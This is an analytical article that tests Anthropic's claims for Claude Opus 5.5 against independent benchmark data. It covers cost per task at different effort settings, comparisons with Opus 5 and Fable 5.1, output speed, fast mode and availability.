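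## Do independent tests find the saving?

At the default settings, independent tests find a larger saving than Anthropic claims. Figures from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many developers' AI models through the same tests, suggest that Opus 5.5 costs about 65% less per task than Opus 5 when both use their defaults, and scores slightly higher. At max effort, Opus 5.5 costs 2% more than Opus 5 on the company's Intelligence Index and 21% more on its Coding Agent Index, though it also scores higher on both.

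Artificial Analysis chooses the tasks and measures the costs itself, but it sometimes works with developers before a launch. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) says that the company helped Anthropic evaluate that model before its release.

### How Artificial Analysis calculates cost per task

The Intelligence Index combines ten evaluations. Some are long tasks for agents, such as Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming through a command line, and AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows in business software. Others are sets of questions, such as Humanity's Last Exam, which tests knowledge and reasoning.

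Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* explains how the company calculates cost per task. It totals the cost of each evaluation, pricing input, cache reads, cache writes, thinking and answers separately, then divides that total by the number of tasks in the evaluation. The published figure is the average of the ten results, weighted in the same way as the score.

This method tests Anthropic's claim well because it includes both the lower prices and any change in the number of tokens. But the weighting can hide large changes in cost. Suppose an index gave equal weight to 100 long tasks that cost $10 each and 1,000 short questions that cost 50 cents each. The weighted cost per task would be $5.25 and the total bill $1,500. If a new model cost 5% less on the long tasks and twice as much on the short questions, the weighted cost per task would still be $5.25, but the total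 bill would rise to $1,950.

Something similar seems to have happened with Opus 5.5 at max effort. Its weighted cost per task was $5.98, compared with $5.86 for Opus 5, but running the whole index cost 20% more ($8,708, up from $7,275). Total output rose by 86%, from 140 million tokens to 260 million, while weighted output per task rose by 63%, so the extra output must have been greatest in evaluations that count for more in the total bill than in the index. "About the same cost at max effort" is true of the weighted average, but a customer with a different mix of work could easily pay a fifth more.

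### Results at each effort setting

The table shows results from version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index. The figures for Opus 5 come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, which lists the model at all five effort settings.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, low | 39 | $1.10 | 15,000 |
| Opus 5, medium | 45 | $2.19 | 29,000 |
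| Opus 5, high (default) | 48 | $3.61 | 46,000 |
| Opus 5, xhigh | 50 | $4.88 | 61,000 |
| Opus 5, max | 51 | $5.86 | 73,000 |
| Opus 5.5, medium (default) | 51 | about $1.25 | – |
| Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $5.98 | 119,000 |

The row for Opus 5.5 at medium effort is less exact than the others. Digital Matters, using Artificial Analysis' data, reports that Opus 5.5 at medium effort matched Opus 5's max-effort score "for a little over a fifth of the cost". A fifth of Opus 5's $5.86 is $1.17, so $1.25 is a reasonable estimate. Digital Matters also gives 73,000 output tokens per task for Opus 5 at max effort, the same as in version 4.3.2, so its comparison probably uses that version too.

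In the Opus 5 rows, lowering the effort setting from high to medium reduced the cost per task by 39%, from $3.61 to $2.19, and the score by three points. Customers willing to accept slightly worse results could therefore have made this saving on this kind of work in July, without a new model or a price cut.

Lowering the effort setting from high to medium cut input and output costs by similar percentages. At $25 per million tokens, output cost fell 37%, from about $1.15 per task to $0.73. The combined cost of ordinary input and the cache fell 40%, from $2.46 to $1.47. Prices were the same at both settings, so the model must have read and stored much less text at medium effort, probably because it took fewer steps.

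Opus 5.5 at max effort shows the reverse. Its output cost about $2.38 per task, compared with $1.83 for Opus 5, because a 63% increase in tokens outweighed the 20% price cut. The rest of the bill fell only 11%, from $4.03 to $3.60. Anthropic cut the prices of ordinary input and cache writes by 20% and cache reads by 60%, so Opus 5.5 must have processed over 10% more input than Opus 5, and probably much more if most of it came from the cache.

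The max-effort result is "with fallback", so it also depends a little on other models, which could answer when Anthropic's safeguards flagged a request. According to Anthropic's product page, the substitutes in its own tests were Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Both are priced higher than Opus 5.5, so fallback may have slightly raised the cost as well as affected the score.

List prices alone don't predict any of these costs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has the same input and output prices as Opus 5.5, and its cache reads cost twice as much. But at max effort it cost $1.99 per task, a third of what Opus 5.5 cost, because it produced 29,000 output tokens while Opus 5.5 produced 119,000. It also scored 11 points lower than Opus 5.5.

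### Four ways to compare the models

Whether Opus 5.5 looks much cheaper, somewhat cheaper or slightly more expensive than Opus 5 depends on what the comparison holds constant.

| Comparison | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | Change in cost | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at default effort | high, $3.61 | medium, about $1.25 | −65% | +3 |
| Both at medium effort | $2.19 | about $1.25 | −43% | +6 |
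| Both at max effort | $5.86 | $5.98 | +2% | +7 |
| Both with a score of 51 | max, $5.86 | medium, about $1.25 | −79% | none |

Anthropic's claim of a 40% saving concerns the default settings, so the comparable figure is the 65% in the top row. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact cost of Opus 5.5 at medium effort. That cost is described as a little over a fifth of what Opus 5 cost at max effort, but it would have to be 37%, or $2.17, for the saving to be only 40%.

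The saving may be larger on the index because its tasks are hard. Even at low effort, Opus 5 averaged 15,000 output tokens per task. Such tasks leave a model more thinking to cut than the short questions and routine edits that may be part of Anthropic's "typical workloads". If that is the reason, the two figures don't contradict each other, and customers with demanding work can expect to save more than 40% at the default settings.

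The comparison at medium effort is the most useful one for customers who already ran Opus 5 at that setting. On these figures, they still save about 43% and get a score six points higher. If cache reads make up between a third and a half of the Opus 5 bill, the price cuts alone save 33 to 40%. Opus 5.5 would then need to use only 5 to 14% fewer tokens than Opus 5 at the same setting to reach 43%, and given the uncertainty about the $1.25, the difference could be close to zero. Most of the reduction in tokens between the two defaults therefore probably comes from the lower effort setting.

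The saving shrinks at higher settings. Going from medium to max multiplies the cost of Opus 5.5 by almost five, compared with less than three for Opus 5. For customers who choose high or xhigh on both models, the change in cost is probably between the 43% saving at medium and the 2% increase at max.

Most of the results for Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's product page come from max effort, but the company claims the saving for medium effort, the default. A customer who wants the advertised scores has to use max effort, where Opus 5.5 is no cheaper than Opus 5.

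Comparing the models at equal scores gives the largest saving, but that saving applies only to customers who paid for Opus 5 at max effort because they needed its best work. They can now get work of similar quality for about a fifth of the price. An index score is an average, so two models that both score 51 may do well on different tasks. A company that depends on one kind of work should test that work before it lowers the effort setting.

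Earlier Claude models also tended to do more work and cost more than their predecessors at max effort. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Opus 5 cost $2.03 per task at this setting, 13% more than Opus 4.8 at $1.80, although the two models had identical prices. At high and xhigh effort, however, Opus 5 could outperform Opus 4.8 for less money. Sonnet 5 at max effort used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and took roughly three times as many agentic turns.

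### Coding agents at max effort

Artificial Analysis also tests models as programming agents. Its Coding Agent Index covers questions about code repositories, fixes to existing code and work in a terminal. At max effort, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 and cost noticeably more.

| | Opus 5, max | Opus 5.5, max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Cost per task | $10.79 | $13.04 | +21% |
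| Tokens per task | 11.4 million | 15.6 million | +37% |
| Average cost per million tokens | $0.95 | $0.84 | −12% |

Anthropic cut every price by at least 20%, but the average cost of a token fell by only 12%. Opus 5.5 produced 2.4 times as much output as Opus 5 but used only 37% more tokens in total, so output tokens, which are the most expensive, made up a larger share. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* warns that token counts and costs can diverge for this reason.

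These totals and Anthropic's list prices suggest that cache reads made up about half of the Opus 5 bill. If all 11.4 million tokens had been cache reads, at $0.50 per million, they would have cost $5.70, but the actual bill was $5.09 higher. Every other kind of token costs at least $5 per million, so at most about 1.1 million tokens were not cache reads. Cache reads therefore cost between roughly $5.10 and $5.60.

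At that share, the price cuts alone save 40%. If Opus 5.5 had used the same tokens as Opus 5, it would have cost about $6.50 per task, and even with 37% more of every kind of token it would have cost about $8.90. The increase to $13.04 came from the extra output and the new text written to the cache. For programming agents, then, the price cuts are large enough to deliver the saving Anthropic claims, but at max effort Opus 5.5 uses enough extra tokens to cost more than Opus 5.

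Some of that extra spending produces better results. If the score were the percentage of tasks completed, Opus 5.5 would cost $19.76 per completed task and Opus 5 $17.98, a difference of 10% instead of 21%. This adjustment is rough because the index combines several benchmarks. It also leaves out the time people spend repairing failed work, which could easily be worth more than the $2.25 difference in price per attempt.

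### Why some cost figures don't match

Artificial Analysis revises its indexes often, and costs from different versions are not comparable. Its July report gives $2.03 per task for Opus 5 at max effort, and version 4.3.2 gives $5.86. A Japanese-language page from the company gives $11.82, with a score of 44 instead of 51. The model, effort setting and list prices are the same in all three cases, but the set of tasks and the way the company runs them changed.

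The version of the test that produced the $11.82 figure seems to rely heavily on long agent jobs. In that test, Opus 5 processed 9.33 billion input tokens and produced 128 million output tokens, or about 73 input tokens for every output token.

Comparing costs across versions can be misleading. The $5.98 for Opus 5.5 is nearly 200% higher than the July figure but almost 50% lower than $11.82. Within version 4.3.2, the two models' costs differ by 2% at max effort.

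Results from smaller tests also vary widely. suwa_nobu's saving reached 59% when the input was already in the cache but was only 24% in another case. The new prices alone would save 24% if cache reads made up a tenth of the Opus 5 bill. A customer who rarely reuses input may therefore save less than 40%, even though Artificial Analysis found more than that at the default settings.

### Short, simple calls

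None of these benchmarks covers the customers most likely to lose money by switching, who ran many tiny jobs, such as sorting emails, on Opus 5 with thinking turned off. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) confirm that customers can't turn thinking off on Opus 5.5, and tell developers to control its depth with the effort setting instead.

Suppose a company sends an email and some instructions, 1,000 tokens in all, and receives a 20-token answer. On Opus 5 without thinking, the call costs 0.55 cents. On Opus 5.5 it costs 0.44 cents before any thinking. The 0.11-cent difference pays for 55 thinking tokens at $20 per million, which is around 40 words, or a couple of sentences. If the model thinks for longer than that, the call costs more than it did on Opus 5.

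For any call that doesn't use the cache, the break-even point is

thinking tokens = input tokens ÷ 20 + output tokens ÷ 4

because the price cut saves $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, and each million thinking tokens costs $20.

| Call | Input tokens | Output tokens | 1,000 calls on Opus 5, no thinking | 1,000 calls on Opus 5.5, before thinking | Break-even thinking tokens per call |
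|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label a short message | 200 | 5 | $1.13 | $0.90 | 11 |
| Sort an email | 1,000 | 20 | $5.50 | $4.40 | 55 |
| Draft a reply | 1,000 | 500 | $17.50 | $14.00 | 175 |
| Summarize a long document | 10,000 | 200 | $55.00 | $44.00 | 550 |

Thinking tokens can most easily erase the saving on calls with little input and very short answers. If Opus 5.5 used 200 thinking tokens to sort each email, 1,000 calls would cost $8.40, or 53% more than on Opus 5. With the same 200 tokens, the long document would still cost 13% less.

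Caching lowers the break-even point, even though cache reads had the deepest price cut. If 900 of the email's 1,000 input tokens come from the cache, Opus 5.5 is 32% cheaper before thinking, instead of 20%. But the call then costs so little that the saving pays for only 23 thinking tokens.

The saving on such calls therefore depends mainly on how much Opus 5.5 thinks. Vonk assumes that even a simple classification always includes some thinking. That may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic describes the model's thinking as "adaptive" as well as always on. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, which covers earlier Claude models, explains that in this mode the model decides whether and how much to think, and may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower effort levels. If Opus 5.5 works the same way, "always on" means that developers can't turn thinking off, but the model may still skip it on some easy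 calls.

Customers can check whether they would save money by sending a few hundred typical calls at low effort and comparing the average number of thinking tokens with the break-even point. This comparison applies only to customers who had turned thinking off on Opus 5, because the others were already paying for thinking tokens, which now cost 20% less each.

Some of this work may not need an Opus model. Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus 5.5 for both input and output, and at high effort or below, developers can still turn off the thinking it does before answering. With thinking off, 1,000 of the email calls would cost $2.20 on Sonnet 5.5, half of what they cost on Opus 5.5 before the cost of its thinking is added.

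## Does Opus 5.5 match Fable 5.1 on most work?

Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on the kinds of work that Anthropic and outside companies have tested. At max effort, it scores higher on almost every test that compares the two directly. At medium effort, its default, they are probably about level. But the longest of these comparisons lasted 12 hours, so this is less certain for jobs that run for days, which Anthropic advertised as a strength of the Fable models.

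Anthropic's announcement says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 "on most work". But its *System Card* (2026), a safety and capability report published the same day, says the model matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 "on many evaluations".

### Anthropic's scores

The most detailed launch result is for Terminal-Bench 4.0, the command-line programming test. Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%, Fable 5.1 55.8% and Opus 5 52.3%. Anthropic also published standard errors, which estimate how far a score might be off by chance. They are 2.6 points for Opus 5.5 and between 1.6 and 2 for the other Claude models. The standard error of the difference between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is therefore at most 3.3 points. Opus 5.5's lead of 10.6 points is more than three times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

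Anthropic reports this score at xhigh effort, where Opus 5.5 did best, and most of the model's other scores at max. Choosing the best setting after seeing the results tends to raise a score a little, but is unlikely to add ten points. Anthropic's test setup also seems sound, since its result for Opus 5 is within half a point of the one on the public leaderboard.

The launch table also covered other programming and office tests. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic lance Claude Opus 5.5, aux performances de Fable 5.1* (2026) lists Opus 5.5 at 54.4% on FrontierCode v1.1 and 57.8% on CursorBench 4.0, which both test programming agents, and at 1,846 on GDPval-AA v2.1. In GDPval-AA, models produce finished professional work, such as documents, and are rated by Elo, a system borrowed from chess. Franzen reports that the launch scores "largely exceed" Fable 5.1's.

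The GDPval-AA score of 1,846 can't be compared with the 1,853 that Fable 5.1 scored when it came out. Fable 5.1's score was on version 2 of the test, and scores from different versions are not comparable.

Anthropic later published a longer comparison on the product page for Fable 5.2, Fable 5.1's successor. The table below combines it with the Terminal-Bench 4.0 result. Both models ran at their highest available effort, except on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and where noted.

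| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography | Read charts without tools | 64.4% | 44.8% | +19.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source programs | 45.5% | 32.4% (xhigh) | +13.1 |
| RoboDojo Sim | Control simulated robots | 39.4% | 27.6% | +11.8 |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business workflows | 42.5% | 31.4% | +11.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Program through a command line | 66.4% (xhigh) | 55.8% | +10.6 |
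| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Carry out scientific research tasks | 58.7% | 52.6% | +6.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Work as a programming agent | 62.3% | 56.3% | +6.0 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operate a computer | 87.2% | 83.5% | +3.7 |
| WANDR | Search for information as an agent | 72.3% | 68.7% | +3.6 |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 21.3% | 17.9% | +3.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions with tools | 67.7% | 65.6% | +2.1 |
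| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce office work that meets set criteria | 61.2% | 61.5% | −0.3 |

Five of the leads are above 10 points and four are below 4. The smaller leads may be due to chance. At launch, Anthropic reported a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science. If the later scores are about as uncertain, the standard error of the difference is between 5 and 7 points, and the 6.1-point lead could easily be chance. That lead amounts to about four of the test's 70 tasks.

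Fable 5.1 leads only on AA-Briefcase in the table, and its 0.3-point margin is effectively a tie. Opus 5.5 leads 1,800 to 1,669 in the same test's Elo rating, which combines the criteria with the quality of the analysis and presentation. In chess, a player with that lead would be expected to score about 68%. Because the models meet the criteria equally often, Opus 5.5's lead must come from better analysis, better presentation or both. Presentation is the more likely source, because in September Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Fable 5.1 above Opus 5 for analysis but below it for presentation.

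Anthropic published this table to promote Fable 5.2, and a low score for Fable 5.1 makes the new model's progress look larger. However, in its October report on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, the outside evaluator Artificial Analysis (2026) measured Opus 5.5 at 46% on FrontierCode 2.0 and 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science, both within half a point of Anthropic's figures. On FrontierCode, a solution counts only if a project's maintainer would accept it, and failing any essential check scores zero. No other model in the report exceeded 42% on FrontierCode, so Fable 5.1 was at least four points behind Opus 5.5.

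The October report also shows a larger gap on expert questions than Anthropic's table does. On HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question revision of Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Fable 5.1 scored 60%. With 1,000 questions, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

For cybersecurity and biology, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with different safeguards. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 led by three to six points on all three cybersecurity and biology tests in the later table. Anthropic reports in the system card that the models differed only modestly on biological and chemical risks, and that Opus 5.5 kept several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 did slightly better at planning and running a simulated covert influence campaign, one of the few tests that the older model won. That test used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training.

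According to Vonk, Anthropic cautioned in the announcement that benchmark margins are a less reliable guide to real differences at this level, and that in its own use the gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is narrower than the difference in scores. Vonk found this caveat unusual for a launch page and believed it more than anything else there. It deserves some weight because it goes against Anthropic's interest in selling the new model, although the company was also still selling Fable 5.1 at 2.5 times the input price. The caveat explains why Anthropic claims only that Opus 5.5 performs "at the level of" Fable 5.1, even though Opus 5.5 scores ten points higher on some tests.

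### Rebuilding whole programs

In the longest direct comparison, Anthropic's HAProxy trial described earlier, Opus 5.5 ported the program from C to Rust in 9.5 hours. Fable 5.1 took 12 hours, and Opus 5.5 cost 51% less. Such a port usually involves restructuring the code as well as translating it, because Rust has strict rules about how programs use memory.

Vonk's account describes one port by each model and does not compare the quality of the results. The trial is evidence that Opus 5.5 can finish a long job sooner and for less money, but not that its work was as good.

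Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tests a similar skill on 200 programs in *ProgramBench*, which does measure quality. The model gets a compiled program that it can run but whose source code it can't see, and a description of how the program should behave. It must write a new version from scratch within 1,000 steps and six hours. It has no internet access and may not use tools that reveal the original code. Hidden tests then check whether the new version behaves like the original.

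| | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed every test | 37 (18.5%) | 14 (7.0%) |
| Programs that passed at least 95% of tests | 130 | 107 |
| Average share of tests passed | 87.0% | 82.7% |
| Time per program | 2 h 24 min | 2 h 27 min |
| Cost per program | $68.05 | $58.52 |
| Total cost ÷ programs that passed every test | $368 | $836 |

Opus 5.5 did better on every measure of quality, but by very different margins. It produced 2.6 times as many perfect copies, while its average share of passed tests was only about four percentage points higher. When only perfect copies count, small differences in reliability become large differences in score, which may partly explain why Anthropic's staff notice less of a gap in daily use.

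Opus 5.5 cost 16% more per program than Fable 5.1, which contradicts the HAProxy trial. Every kind of token is 20 to 60% cheaper on Opus 5.5, so it must have used about 1.5 to 2.9 times as many, if all kinds rose in the same proportion. Artificial Analysis' October index falls between the two results. On it, Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task and Fable 5.1 $13.04 at max effort, a saving of 23%.

Opus 5.5 at max effort may cost half as much as Fable 5.1 on one long programming job and slightly more on another, so the 51% saving on HAProxy doesn't reliably predict savings on other work. On these results, though, Opus 5.5 is still cheaper for a customer who needs a program to work perfectly, because each success costs less than half as much.

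### Reports without invented figures

In Anthropic's other long trial, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each had to write a quarterly report on a company, using a copy of the web in which the company's earnings release was hard to find. Software checked every figure and quotation, and a report failed if it contained a single invented figure. Of the 18 reports by Opus 5.5, 16 passed, while none by Fable 5.1 or Opus 5 did.

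With only 18 reports, the true pass rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between about 67% and 97%. Even 67% is far from zero, so the difference is probably real for this task.

The gap may still come from a modest difference in accuracy per figure. Suppose each report contains 50 figures and quotations, and the model gets each one right independently of the others. A model that is right 99.8% of the time would produce a report with no errors about nine times in ten, while one that is right 90% of the time would do so about once in 200. Someone who checked only three or four numbers in a report would probably find no errors from either model.

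Anthropic deliberately made the task's key document hard to find, which makes a model more likely to guess at the missing information. A customer who attaches the earnings release to the request makes guessing much less likely, and would probably see a smaller difference.

Outside tests suggest that guessing was a weakness of Fable 5.1. In September, Artificial Analysis tested it on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model can decline to answer. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy the company had measured, at 67.2%. But when it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one 72.6% of the time instead of declining, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. In October, Opus 5.5 had the best score of any model on a revised version of the test, which rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones.

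Office work also requires a model to follow instructions over long stretches of text. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes results from HANDBOOK.md, a test in which agents must follow company policy while using a business's internal tools. Opus 5.5 scored 52.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 47.1%, both at max effort, so each model still failed about half of the test.

### What changes at medium effort

Opus 5.5 scores 51 on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis' index at medium effort, its default, and 58 at max effort, the setting used for most of the scores above. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 53 at max effort. That score is probably from version 4.3.2 too, because the comparison also gives Opus 5 a 51, which is its score in that version.

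At max effort, Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.1 by five points. At its default setting, it scores two points below Fable 5.1's best score, so a buyer who keeps the default won't get that lead.

But Fable 5.1 also needs max effort to reach 53. On the older version of the index that Artificial Analysis used in September, it scored 66 at max, 65 at xhigh and 58 at low. If its default was high, like that of Fable 5.2, its default score on the newer scale would be slightly below 53, and the two models would be about level at their default settings. "At the level of Fable 5.1" therefore describes Opus 5.5 as most customers use it better than the benchmark table does.

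The models differ much more in cost than in score. With all of them at max effort, Fable 5.1 cost 1.6 times as much as Opus 5 in the September test and 1.3 times as much as Opus 5.5 in October. Applying these ratios to the costs in version 4.3.2 gives two estimates for Fable 5.1, about $9.40 and $7.80 per task.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, medium | 51 | about $1.25 |
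| Fable 5.1, max | 53 | roughly $8 to $9 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $5.98 |

By these estimates, a customer who switches from Fable 5.1 at max to Opus 5.5 at medium loses two points and saves about 85%. Switching to Opus 5.5 at max instead gains five points and still saves about a quarter or more.

Staying at medium effort probably hurts results more on harder work. When Artificial Analysis made its index more difficult in October, it found that effort settings mattered more. On the new version, Opus 5.5 scores 58 at max and 35 at low. Medium may be as good as max for tidying a spreadsheet but much worse for a difficult programming job, so the 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a poor guide to what a customer will get at the default setting. It makes sense to try demanding work at medium first and raise the setting only if the results aren't good enough.

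### Where Fable 5.1 may still be better

Fable 5.1 leads some outside rankings. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the model's results on 32 tests, and it ranks first on four of them. One is an immigration test covering 26 models, on which it scored 75.4%. The other three cover between 93 and 143 models each. Fable 5.1 is third on ProgramBench, which it would have led before Opus 5.5 was released, so these rankings date from after that release. Vals AI had therefore probably run Opus 5.5 on at least some of the four tests, and if so, Fable 5.1 beat it there. The margins on the three tests with more models may be small, since Fable 5.1 scored between 90% and 93% on them and strong models tend to have similar scores near the top of a scale.

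Very long unattended jobs are the other possible exception. TechSpot reported that Ramp ran Fable 5.1 for 38 hours on one machine-learning task. That run is good evidence that Fable 5.1 can work for more than a day, but Opus 5.5 had not come out yet. HAProxy took the two models 12 hours at most, and ProgramBench stops them after six. A model that does better over ten hours might do worse over 40, because small mistakes can accumulate and the agent has to keep track of a much longer history.

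In early September, Fable 5.1 also scored 35.0% to Opus 5's 32.1% on Vals AI's RSI Index, a set of five autonomous AI research and development tasks, and led on four of them. Opus 5.5 may have caught up since then, as Anthropic's system card places its AI research abilities "at or slightly above" those of Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for the most ambitious technical work, and describes its use on engineering jobs that run for days and involve hundreds of agents. These claims about Fable 5.2 are not evidence that Fable 5.1 was better than Opus 5.5 at such jobs. In Anthropic's later table, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 on every test except the AA-Briefcase Elo rating.

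### What "most work" can mean

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim for programming, operating a computer, searching for information, reading charts and producing professional documents, if the job takes no more than about half a day. For this work, a customer with no special reason to prefer Fable 5.1 can reasonably start with Opus 5.5. The evidence is strongest for programming, where several independent tests agree, and weaker for scientific research, where the lead on Terminal-Bench-Science could be due to chance.

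The direct comparisons don't cover ordinary conversation, teaching, fiction or translation between human languages, which make up a good deal of what people do in the Claude apps. They also don't test which model's code is easier to maintain over months, although FrontierCode comes close by assessing whether a maintainer would accept a change. Security and biology work is a separate case because the safeguards may pass a request to another model. Anyone who depends on Fable 5.1 for one of these uses, or for jobs that run for days, would need to try both models on the same work, with Opus 5.5 at the effort setting they intend to pay for.

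## How much faster is Opus 5.5, and where can it be used?

Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 produces output more than 30% faster than Opus 5. If both models write the same number of tokens, this cuts the time spent generating them by about 23%. At the default settings the cut is probably closer to half, because Opus 5.5 also writes less. At max effort it writes so much more that it probably takes longer than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 is available through Anthropic's API, three large cloud services, GitHub Copilot and the paid Claude plans.

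### Output speed and waiting time

Output speed is the number of tokens a model produces per second once it has started. Levytam (2026) states the claim as "more than 30% faster output than Opus 5" in *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5 With Lower Prices and Faster Output*. Oberoi shortens it to "30% faster" under the headline, which could be read to mean that whole jobs finish 30% sooner.

Artificial Analysis measured Opus 5 at 53 to 57 tokens per second. The last column of the table adds 30% to those speeds to estimate Opus 5.5's speed from Anthropic's claim.

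| Effort | Opus 5, tokens per second | Opus 5, wait before the answer starts | Opus 5, time to finish a 500-token answer | Opus 5.5, implied tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | 2.8 s | 12.0 s | 70 |
| Medium | 57 | 4.8 s | 13.6 s | 74 |
| High | 56 | 18.0 s | 27.0 s | 73 |
| Xhigh | 53 | 30.8 s | 40.2 s | 69 |
| Max | 54 | 62.6 s | 71.9 s | 70 |

Output speed hardly changes with the effort setting, but the wait is more than 20 times as long at max effort as at low, because the model thinks for longer before it answers. A model with a high output speed can therefore still be slow to use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 73 tokens per second at max effort, compared with Opus 5's 54, but took 137 seconds to finish the same kind of answer, almost twice as long as Opus 5.

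The new default effort may therefore shorten the wait for an answer more than the higher speed does. On Opus 5, going from high to medium effort cut the time for a 500-token answer from 27 seconds to under 14. If Opus 5.5 generates about as much thinking at medium effort as Opus 5 did, and everything runs 30% faster, the same answer would take between 10 and 11 seconds.

Opus 5.5 may be slower for customers who ran Opus 5 with thinking turned off. At 57 tokens per second, Opus 5 could write a 20-token label for an email in about a third of a second. If Opus 5.5 first uses 200 thinking tokens, the same label takes about three seconds at 74 tokens per second.

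Users can shorten the wait a little by changing their prompts. Osmani (2026), in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, advises deleting lines such as "think carefully", because the model already thinks before every reply. In a test in a chat product, removing such a line made replies start sooner, with no clear loss of quality. For simple questions, Osmani suggests adding "Answer directly."

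### How extra tokens can cancel the gain

A model's generating time is the number of tokens it produces divided by its speed. Compared with Opus 5, then,

generating time on Opus 5.5 ÷ generating time on Opus 5 = ratio of output tokens ÷ 1.3

If both models write the same amount, the result is 0.77, or 23% less time. The gain disappears when Opus 5.5 writes 30% more than Opus 5. The table applies the formula to the token counts from Artificial Analysis' tests. The first ratio assumes Opus 5.5 writes as much at medium effort as Opus 5 did.

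| Comparison | Output tokens, Opus 5.5 ÷ Opus 5 | Change in generating time |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, both at default effort | about 0.63 | −52% |
| Equal output | 1.00 | −23% |
| Break-even | 1.30 | none |
| Intelligence Index, both at max effort | 1.63 | +25% |
| Coding Agent Index, both at max effort | 2.4 | +85% |

As with cost, the gain is large at the default settings and disappears at max.

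An agent spends only part of its working time generating text. It also waits for programs to run, files to open and web pages to load, and a faster model doesn't shorten those waits. If a job takes 60 minutes of generating text and 30 minutes of running tests, a model that generates text 30% faster reduces the total from 90 minutes to 76, or by 15%.

Taking fewer steps helps with both parts. In early testing, GitHub (2026) found that Opus 5.5 resolved about as many tasks as Opus 5 with significantly fewer steps and tokens. Oberoi mentions a stronger result from a GitHub tester, who found that Opus 5.5 solved more terminal tasks than Opus 5 in less than half the steps.

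Faster output and fewer tokens explain only part of the time saved on the 200,000-line codebase audit. Producing 60% fewer tokens at 1.3 times the speed would have cut Opus 5's roughly 20 hours to about six, but Opus 5.5 finished in under three. The rest may have come from less waiting for tools, or from several agents working at once. Osmani writes that early testers had the model coordinate parallel subagents (helper agents that each take part of a job) on long audits and migrations. Working in parallel shortens a job but doesn't reduce the tokens the customer pays for.

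### Fast mode

Fast mode makes Opus 5.5 up to 2.5 times as fast as its standard speed. It costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, twice the standard price. According to Anthropic's product page, fast mode is available in Claude Code and on the Claude Platform.

Opus 5 had a fast mode on the same two services. Anthropic described it as about 2.5 times the default speed at twice the base price, or $10 and $50. The new fast mode is 20% cheaper. If the 2.5 multiple holds for both models, the new fast mode is also faster, at roughly 180 tokens per second instead of 140.

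Fast mode cuts an hour of generation to 24 minutes at best. The $6.70 agent session from the price comparison would cost $13.40 in fast mode, assuming cache prices double along with the others. This is slightly less than the $14.25 it would cost on Fable 5.1 at ordinary speed, and much less than the $21.75 for Opus 5 in fast mode.

Fast mode can be good value for a programmer who waits for each reply, since a few dollars may save half an hour of work. It makes little sense for an overnight job. If the job's requests don't depend on one another, the batch service can process them for $2 and $10, a quarter of the fast-mode price.

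Customers can also get quicker answers by lowering the effort setting, which reduces the bill but may make the work worse. Fast mode shortens the wait without lowering effort, but it doubles the bill.

### Where developers can use it

| Service | Who can use Opus 5.5 | How they pay | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform, including the API | Developers | By the token | Yes |
| Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry | Customers of each cloud | Through the cloud provider | Not listed |
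| GitHub Copilot | Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise users | By usage, at Anthropic's list price | Not listed |
| Claude apps and Claude Code | Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise subscribers | Mostly a flat fee with usage limits | Claude Code only |

Impress Watch's *Claude Opus 5.5登場 Fable 5.1並みの性能をOpus 5より40%安価に* (2026) reported at launch that the model was already available in Claude and would also roll out on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so some cloud customers may have received it a little later. Anthropic's own list includes all three clouds. Amazon sells models from Anthropic and other companies through a service called Bedrock, and Foundry is Microsoft's equivalent.

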